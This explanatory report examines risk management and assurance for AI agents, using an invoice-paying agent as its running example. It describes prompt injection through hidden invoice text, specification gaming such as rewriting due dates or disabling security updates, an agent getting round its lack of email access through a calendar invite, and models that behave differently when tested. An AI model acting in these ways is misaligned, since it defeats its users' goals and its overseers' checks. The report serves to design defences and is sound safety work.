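# Risk management for AI agents: what practitioners have and what they lack

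## AI agents and the work of managing their risks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent can book a flight for its user instead of only recommending one, as a chatbot would. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

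Managing an agent's risks means working out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and keeping the harm within limits that someone has accepted. Researchers, companies and governments often say that this practice has only begun. Looking at what it would involve for one agent helps in judging whether they are right.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company that buys parts from several hundred suppliers might have its finance team use an agent to process invoices. The agent would read the suppliers' emails, check each invoice against a ledger of orders and deliveries, and pay the ones that match.

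An invoice for €4,200 arrives by email. The scaffold, which is the software around the AI model, passes the email's text to the model along with the finance team's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools, in this case to look up the order in the ledger. The scaffold runs the call and returns the result, which shows that the order was for €4,200 and the goods were delivered. The model produces a second tool call, to pay the invoice, and the scaffold sends it to the bank. A third call writes the supplier's name and account number to the agent's memory, which persists from one task to the next. Permissions limit what the agent can do. For instance, it may be allowed to read the ledger but not alter it, and the bank may refuse any payment from it above a certain sum.

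In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, divides the system into four layers in its reply: the model, the tools, the scaffold (which it calls the "harness") and the environment in which everything runs. The environment sets the hard limits, such as which files and networks the agent can reach.

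Programmers wrote every step of older payment software in advance. A payment agent instead uses a model to choose the next step based on the text it has received, some of which was written by strangers. This lets the agent handle an invoice in an unusual format, but it also means nobody can list beforehand everything the agent might do.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Staufer and colleagues required four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals (in practice, at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), the power to change things outside the conversation, and generality. The invoice agent has the first three but probably lacks generality, since it does only one job. Narrow agents are much easier to confine.

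### Five levels of autonomy

The same agent can operate with a great deal of user involvement or almost none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role.

| Level | The user is | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | A clerk decides what to do with each invoice. The agent looks up an order or extracts a total on request. |
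| 2 | a collaborator | Clerk and agent plan and share the day's invoices. The clerk can take over the agent's part at any moment. |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and carries out the payment run. It asks the clerk for preferences, such as whom to pay first when cash is short. |
| 4 | an approver | The agent works alone except in cases fixed beforehand, such as a payment to a new account, which need the clerk's consent. |
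| 5 | an observer | The agent pays whatever it accepts. The clerk can only watch. |

Scales of this kind go back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). That framework adopts the five levels and pairs higher autonomy with stricter controls. The labels are easy to confuse, though, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a rival scale that uses two of them in the opposite order. Level 2 on that scale is AI as a consultant and level 3 is AI as a collaborator, since the labels describe the machine's role instead of the person's.

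Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator could run unsupervised all day and do little harm. The finance team therefore has to decide separately whether to connect the agent to the bank and whether a person must approve before it moves money.

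### The risk management cycle

The team first identifies hazards. The agent might pay a forged invoice, pay a genuine one twice, or send details from the ledger to an outsider. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six national cyber security agencies wrote together, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers, including the ability to approve payments. The logs look normal because they record every action under the name of a trusted agent.

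The next step is to estimate likelihood and severity. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, two of them carry forged account details, and the agent pays one forgery in four. The company then makes one wrongful payment every two months. At €8,000 each, the expected loss is 2 × ¼ × €8,000 = €4,000 a month. The one-in-four rate is the least reliable of these figures. A new agent has no track record to base it on, and unlike the failure rate of a pump, it is unstable, because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to rate actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood. A payment is less risky, for example, if the bank can recall it.

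The team then chooses controls. It could require a clerk's consent for large payments. It could also restrict the payment tool to accounts that a colleague has confirmed by telephone. As Anthropic has observed, an agent that makes payments need not be able to pay just anyone. This restriction applies least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its present task needs, but it also means that each new supplier must wait for a telephone call.

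Once the agent is running, the team monitors it, for example by comparing the record of tool calls with the bank statement every day. If the team finds a wrongful payment, it responds by suspending the agent's access to the bank, trying to recall the money and looking for other invoices from the same sender. Finally, the team revises the earlier steps, for example after an incident or when the model is replaced by a new version, since the one-in-four figure described the old one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in stages and taking them back after failures, which means repeating this cycle many times.

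### Four sources of harm

A wrongful payment can come about in several ways, and the remedy depends on which.

Outsiders can attack an agent, most simply through prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a forger might add a line of white text to an invoice stating that the supplier's bank details have changed. The model receives the finance team's instructions and the forger's as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which has authority.

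A user can misuse the agent. A dishonest clerk might tell it to add a friend's firm to the ledger and pay it. The six agencies' guidance describes an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The agent can also malfunction without anyone intending harm. It might read €1,450 as €14,500 or invent an order number.

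Lastly, an agent can pursue a goal nobody gave it. If a finance team asks for as few overdue invoices as possible, the agent might lower the count by changing the due dates in the ledger, leaving the suppliers unpaid. Engineers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a target while defeating its purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

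The last two sources are not always distinct, and some of the hardest cases fall between them. Anthropic describes an agent without access to email that passes on a message anyway, by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Its user had assigned the goal and granted access to the calendar, and no component broke, but nobody had authorised the agent to send the message that way. Anthropic argues that American security guidance has no category for such an event. The standard definition of a cyber security incident depends on the absence of "lawful authority", and all seven illustrative incidents in NIST's guide to incident response begin with an attacker. This gap matters in practice because a monitor that looks for stolen passwords and break-ins will not detect an agent that uses valid credentials and permitted actions for the wrong purpose. NIST had already acknowledged the problem,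 though not in guidance. The request for information that Anthropic was answering covers uncompromised models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives, as well as attacks and planted backdoors.

### Who can affect what

Several organisations usually share responsibility for an agent. A model developer trains the model, an agent developer builds the agent on it, and a deployer puts the agent to work. One company may do all three, but the model and the agent often have different developers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depended on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

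The model developer can make the model less prone to arithmetic mistakes and less likely to obey instructions planted in an email. Only the developer can change the training that might give the model an unwanted goal. It can do little about a dishonest clerk, because the clerk's request to pay a new supplier reads exactly like an honest one.

The agent developer decides how the parts fit together. It can have ordinary code compare the invoice with the ledger before any payment goes out, which catches many malfunctions regardless of the model's output. It also decides what the log records and whether the payment tool can be limited to confirmed accounts. These choices affect all four sources of harm, mostly by limiting the consequences.

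The deployer knows its own staff and suppliers, so it is best placed to prevent misuse. It can require two people to approve a new payee and give employees different permissions over the agent. It cannot retrain the model, but it can limit the harm from attacks, malfunctions and unwanted goals by restricting the agent's access, checking its results and switching it off.

Anthropic argues that the scaffold and the environment determine how much damage a failure does, but that deployers tend to examine only the model. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in this argument, which shifts part of the burden onto others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at several universities and companies, reaches much the same conclusion. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every security rule outside it, much as an operating system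 does with the programs it runs.

### Is the practice in its infancy?

Reports from 2025 and 2026 both describe the governance of AI agents as being at an early stage. *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 field guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that the study of how to govern agents and the development of measures for doing so "remain in their infancy", with only a few researchers working on them. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, brought together by Singapore, published a report that sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks and calls the governance of agents "a nascent field". They found less agreement among developers and governments on agents' risks than on longer-established AI risks, and they judged some practices much more mature than others.

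IAPS and the Singapore group were describing different things. IAPS was counting people and ideas, at a time when agents still struggled with tasks longer than an hour. Six national agencies have since written joint guidance and NIST has run a public consultation, so that count is out of date. The Singapore group was describing how far practices have settled and spread. Neither the size of the field nor the maturity of its practices shows whether the controls work.

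Some security researchers doubt that the field is so new. They argue that most agent failures are familiar security failures, with remedies that have been known for decades. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the fullest case for this view. It analyses eleven real attacks on commercial agents and finds that each one broke at least one long-established principle. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, and in at least six, the agent had more access than its task required. Anthropic partly agrees, describing the weaknesses of the tools that agents connect to, such as excessive access and careless handling of credentials, as "familiar from earlier eras of software".

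The eleven cases support only part of the thesis. The researchers chose them as representative attacks by outsiders and did not include malfunctions or unwanted goals, so the cases cannot show what share of all failures is familiar. The researchers do argue that a rule enforced outside the model would block a forbidden action whatever its cause, but they acknowledge open problems in writing such rules. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives a new task in everyday language each time, and the right permissions change with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that traditional techniques can stop many attacks on agents but that some kinds of attack pose new problems that need new solutions. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report a similar view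 in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. They found wide agreement among respondents to NIST's consultation that agents bring novel threats and that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how narrow the agent's job is. The old remedy works well for the invoice agent because a finance team can list whom it may pay. Nobody can draw up such a list in advance for a general assistant that handles whatever its user asks, and a strict one would make the assistant useless. The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, hold both views. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but they consider the standards and tools immature and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would hardly include paying invoices without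 supervision.

A finance director who still wants an AI agent to handle payments needs information that neither camp's general position provides. The director needs to know which controls exist for such an agent and which of them the company can obtain. The director also needs to know how often those controls stop wrongful payments, how often they hold up legitimate ones, and what evidence supports those figures. That evidence may not apply to the company's own suppliers and attackers, so the director needs to know whether it does, and whether anyone other than the firm selling the agent has checked it.

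## What software assurance can prove, and what carries over to agents

A finance director who wants evidence about a payment agent is asking for assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. Engineers have produced assurance for software in aircraft, railways and chemical plants for decades. Their methods give a standard to compare agents with and show how little testing can establish about rare failures.

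### How engineers assure safety-critical software

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers software in civil aircraft. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as a controller that shuts a valve when tank pressure gets too high.

Work under both standards starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and rate how bad each would be. In aviation, a piece of software gets its level from the worst failure it could contribute to, from Level A for software that could bring down the aircraft to Level E for software with no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which correspond to ranges of failure rates. A function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous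 failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and fewer than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

The developers then write requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes code that serves none. At Level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program pays an invoice only if the account is on a confirmed list and the amount is below a limit. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, and one for each condition failing alone.

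Someone other than the author verifies the most critical work, and at SIL 4 the assessor should come from an independent organisation. After each change, the developers work out which requirements, code and tests it affects and verify them again.

Some industries, including nuclear power and railways, also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result. The reviewer can then accept the result but reject the inference from it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended a related approach for software in general. It argued that developers should have to say exactly what they are claiming, because no system is dependable in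 every respect.

A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

### Five marks of a mature practice

These methods suggest five criteria for judging any risk management practice. The fifth comes less from the two standards than from the accident investigators and regulators who work alongside them.

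| Mark | In aviation | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A stated tolerable risk | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | A monthly loss that the finance director has agreed to accept |
| Hazards traced to controls | Every hazard leads to requirements, code and tests | Every way of losing money leads to a control that someone has tested |
| Evidence of known strength | Failure data for parts that wear out; much weaker evidence for software | The share of forged invoices the agent pays, with a margin of error |
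| Independent checking | Separate verifiers, and a regulator | A tester who does not work for the seller |
| Learning from failures | Investigators publish causes, and airlines correct the whole fleet | Other users of the same agent hear about a wrongful payment |

The billion-hour figure is more reasonable than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

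Safety-critical software itself does poorly on the third mark, because completing the required work does not establish a failure rate. DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects. According to the passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence. IEC 61508 does attach failure rates to its levels. But Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about what following a level's practices proves. They also complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

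Certified software has also failed badly by other measures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing and let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash.

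Most commercial software never went through such a process. Companies release accounting programs and web browsers after ordinary testing and fix them when customers complain. DO-178C itself requires little evidence for software whose failure would do little harm. It would therefore be unfair to fault an invoice agent for lacking the evidence behind an autopilot. It is fairer to compare the agent with what it replaces, a payment program and clerks who also sometimes pay forged invoices.

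### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, independently of its other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean run wants to rule out the possibility that a poor agent was lucky. The usual convention is to make the run so long that an agent with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

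(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. A run of that length without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 tasks, the tester needs 2,995 tasks without a failure. The invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, so this would take about six weeks. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would still make two mistakes a month. If the agent fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 tasks in all to support the same claim.

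Rare hazards take longer to test. To show that the agent pays fewer than 1 in 100 forged invoices, the finance team would have to see it reject 299 in a row. Only two forgeries arrive each month, so that would take more than 12 years. The team could write its own forgeries and finish in a day, but the result would depend on how closely they resemble the ones criminals send.

For one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years.

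### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate with any precision.

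They also considered whether repairing faults during testing would help. Using experimental data on six programs, they projected how many bugs the developers would have to remove to reach the target, and that the last of these would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explained that frequent faults appear early, so the ones that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

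Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no initial opinion about a program sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds for a billion hours, an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, unless they already had strong reasons for confidence.

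A good development method is one possible reason, but they found that it adds less than engineers tend to think. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is 11/12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of falling short is far too high for an aircraft.

Testing is still useful for ordinary purposes. Both pairs of researchers were writing about extreme reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini thought developers could often measure modest failure rates accurately. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion target drops to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality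 of Quantifying Software Reliability*, went further and argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one important case. He warned that engineers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were objecting to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. They said that what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence about it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but a tester who runs a hundred million cases needs an automatic checker to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that checker may be faulty.

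### What 271 million driverless miles show

Researchers have applied the same formula to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

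Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is within 4 million miles of RAND's figure, but the mileage alone doesn't show that Waymo has nearly proved its point about deaths, because RAND's figure assumes that no one dies and Waymo reports deaths only as part of a wider category, crashes with serious injuries or worse. The company says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant finding on fatal crashes.

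RAND's figure of 275 million miles is for the easiest of its questions. A fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence accumulates faster. The same test of a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries. Waymo has passed that distance, and its apparent improvement is much larger. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes causing serious injuries or worse, its figures imply about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

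An outside study supports the direction of these results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. The work was laborious because companies had reported events as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage, and it judged the federal data too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

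These results apply to the roads where Waymo drives. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observed that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The mileage also combines many software versions. Waymo explains that separating them would leave too little data on each. It therefore uses the record to show the effect of its service so far, and a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for release.

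Most deployers of AI agents are less able than Waymo to track their systems' failures. Waymo owns its whole fleet, records every mile and can usually tell when a car has crashed. A company whose agent pays a convincing forged invoice may not find out until the real supplier asks for payment.

### Where agents strain the method

The formula gives a useful answer only if several assumptions hold. Older software strains them as well, but agents do so more severely.

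Testers need a fixed specification, because they cannot count failures without knowing what a failure is. Even conventional software does not fully have one. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on IEC 61508, observes that the idea of what software is intended to do must remain partly informal. With an agent, much more stays unstated. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. The agent described earlier had no access to email and passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A test that checked only whether the message arrived would have recorded a success. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues more generally that designers cannot list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so test performance alone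 cannot provide systematic assurance.

The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault and could make the program worse by any amount. Strictly, the count of clean trials returns to zero after every change. An agent changes whenever its developer replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or adds a tool. It may also change through use. The invoice agent stores account details in its memory after each payment, so by its third month it is no longer quite the system the team tested. Reed and colleagues describe how an agent's operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in real use, can shift as its interactions accumulate.

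In practice, no one discards all earlier evidence after each small edit, and doing so would be wasteful. But engineers would need to know how much of that evidence still applies. For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and a new model can differ from the old one in ways its developer did not intend.

Tests must match the operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs that the program receives in use. The same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to the other. A seller's figure of 1 in 1,000 may therefore be of little use to a particular finance team. Attackers add to the problem by searching for inputs that testers left out. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in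 use even if the test tasks are realistic.

Finally, failures must be independent. Suppose the team tests 3,000 invoices from 300 suppliers, and the ten from each supplier look almost identical. An agent that reads the first correctly will probably read the other nine correctly too. The team then has closer to 300 independent trials than 3,000, and the formula supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000.

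Independence also matters when a company adds a second model to check the first. Butler and Finelli analysed the equivalent for conventional software, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Two AI models trained on much the same text may well accept the same forgery, particularly as nearly all prominent agents depend on three families of models.

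### Long tasks and many copies

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each step of a 100-step task succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and no error is corrected, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

The calculation understates how often many real agents succeed. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and try again. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, in which case more of the other tasks finish without errors. But correction works only while an error is still reversible, and a payment to a criminal's account often can't be reversed.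 A team therefore learns more from the rate of uncorrected, harmful errors than from accuracy per step.

Running many copies of an agent could remove some of the difficulty. If 10,000 copies each complete 100 tasks a day, they produce a million trials a day. Three days without a failure would then support a failure rate below 1 in a million tasks, provided that the other assumptions held. Aircraft don't offer this advantage. Many copies can also work through old invoices at the same time, which resembles Butler and Finelli's exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than they are used. For failure rates that matter in ordinary business, this volume overcomes much of the 1993 objection.

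Running many tasks leaves other problems unsolved. Someone has to judge whether each of the million tasks went well, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The trials also take place in different companies, so the average may hide a deployer for whom the agent works badly. Unlike a thousand human clerks, the copies share their faults, so an attacker who finds wording that deceives one can use it on all of them the same day. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. At a million tasks a day, it would take more than eight years to show a failure rate below 1 in a billion, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

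### Assuring the limits instead of the model

The main response to these difficulties is to assure the limits around the model, such as its permissions and the sandbox that isolates it, instead of trying to prove that the model will behave well. Suppose the bank will pay only accounts on a confirmed list and will send no more than €20,000 a day on the agent's instructions. The company then cannot lose more than €20,000 a day through the agent's payments, however the model behaves. The finance director can rely on that figure without knowing how often the agent accepts a forgery.

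Older assurance methods suit the bank's rule well because it is a few lines of code with a fixed specification, it rarely changes, and three tests cover its main decision. They suit the model much less, because no engineer can trace the requirement "recognise a forged invoice" to particular lines of code. Model checking, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach, has a similar problem. According to *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), it assumes well-defined rules for moving from one state to the next, which agents built on language models lack.

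Engineers first have to decide which limits they need. Several groups have recently turned to Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis common in aviation. An analyst maps who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive, then considers how each command could cause harm. The command might be missing, wrong in the circumstances, or given at the wrong time, or it might last too long or stop too soon. For the invoice agent's payment command, the analyst would find hazards such as leaving a genuine supplier unpaid, paying a forger, and paying before the goods arrive. The method suits agents because it can reveal harm that arises even when every component works as designed.

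*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. Its agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's scenario, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals why in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as intended.

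They begin with the people whom the agent affects and what those people value. A leak of private information is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late message is a loss to the colleagues, who value timely notice. They derive requirements from these losses, then turn the requirements into rules that a program can enforce. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient, and each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee. A program separate from the agent would inspect each tool call before it ran. Depending on the rules, it would block the call, allow it, require another call to follow, or ask the user.

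To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the system in Alloy, a language for formal models, and used the Alloy software to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and tell people about the changes under those rules.

This proof is about a model of the system, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a formal proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. Here the result depends on labels that mark data as private or public. If a tool's supplier labels a medical appointment as public, the rule will let it through. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that an open market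 of tools would need an additional way to establish trust in the labels. They also limit their proposal to agents with a single job.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out hazard analysis, and finds hazards such as unrecorded calls to the model and a tampered system description that steers the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems, and turns hazardous states into constraints by inverting them. One constraint is that safeguards must at all times match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. This is a sensible aim, but it is harder to test than a €20,000 daily limit, because a tester could not check it without a way to measure both the safeguards and the model's capabilities and autonomy.

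Limits also fail to prevent some harms. The invoice agent could still pay a confirmed supplier the wrong amount or ignore a genuine invoice for weeks. An attacker could target the procedure for confirming accounts, where much of the risk now lies. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that no single layer of enforcement is adequate for agents in safety-critical settings, however well it is built. Stricter limits also make an agent less useful, a tradeoff that Doshi and colleagues openly accept.

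A safety case can combine the two kinds of evidence. Its overall claim might be that, in this company and with these tools, wrongful payments will cost less than €5,000 a month. The argument would need the daily limit to establish the worst case, tests with forged invoices to estimate the usual loss, and records of how often clerks confirm a false account. The case would have to state which changes invalidate the argument, such as a new model or a higher limit, and should also say how sure its writers are. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) notes that engineers can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty, so expert judgement will probably always play a part.

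Researchers are now adapting safety cases to AI, for example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Most of the safety argument for a narrow agent with firm limits can rest on methods that engineers already trust, but the argument for a general assistant with broad access has to rest mainly on the model's behaviour, where the evidence is weakest.

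## The controls in use and how they work

A careful company would put about a dozen controls around the three tool calls that handled the €4,200 invoice, and it could buy most of them or download them for free. Developers explain in technical documentation what each control should do, but this documentation is weak evidence of how well the control works.

The Singapore group's ten principles give the controls an order.

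| Principle | What it asks for | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access only to what the present task needs | It can pay this supplier €4,200 and no one else |
| Traceable identity | Proof of which agent acted, and for whom | The bank can tell the agent from the clerk |
| Auditability | Records that let investigators reconstruct events | A log of every tool call and its result |
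| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria that fit the agent's autonomy | No unsupervised payments until it passes its tests |
| Adversarial resilience | The capacity to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | A scan of each email for hidden instructions |
| Multi-agent stability | Limits on failures that spread between agents | A supplier's faulty agent cannot set off a run of payments |
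| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did in testing | A daily comparison with the bank statement |
| Interruptibility | A way to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent | One switch that suspends payments |
| Legibility | Explanations that people can follow | A short account of why it paid |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at the points that matter | A clerk's consent for a new account |

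The group began with hazards from published guidance, then looked for practices that several developers or governments had adopted independently. This method identifies controls that organizations agree on, but those controls may still be weak.

### Before the first invoice

Validated deployment starts with deciding what the agent must achieve before it may act alone. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a paper by three IBM employees, proposes listing each of an agent's capabilities in a register, along with the risks it creates, and writing test scenarios for those risks. The payment tool's entry would include the risk of forged account details, so the finance team would write test scenarios with forged details.

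Amazon Web Services, like the six security agencies, favours widening an agent's autonomy in stages. It adds that the system should reduce that autonomy automatically when monitoring detects a security event.

### Permissions for a single task

Companies usually give software an account with a fixed role, such as "accounts payable", which can pay anyone at any time. The Singapore group calls for permissions that change with the task. For example, when an invoice arrives, ordinary code could look up the order and request permission from the company's authorisation service to make one payment of up to €4,200 to the account on file within ten minutes. The service would issue a token, a small piece of signed data that the payment tool presents to the bank. The bank would refuse a request for a larger sum or another payee.

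This protection depends on ordinary code requesting the permission. If the model chose the payee after reading the email, a forger who misled the model would also get a valid permission.

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, lets one service give another limited access. Its traditional permissions are broad and fixed. According to NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), concern about this led to a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests. The extension can describe a single action in detail.

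Some prohibitions should hold whatever the task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an administrator can write rules that block particular tools, and these apply even in the mode that skips approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Khan and colleagues propose writing such rules in a policy language, having a separate program check every tool call against them, and keeping each version of the rules. An investigator could then find out, for example, which rules applied on the day of a wrongful payment.

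### Sandboxes

Invoices arrive as PDFs and spreadsheets, and an agent may write and run small programs to read them. Permission to run programs is very broad, because a program can do almost anything its user can. Huawei Cloud warns that without isolation, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the host machine with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains full control of the machine.

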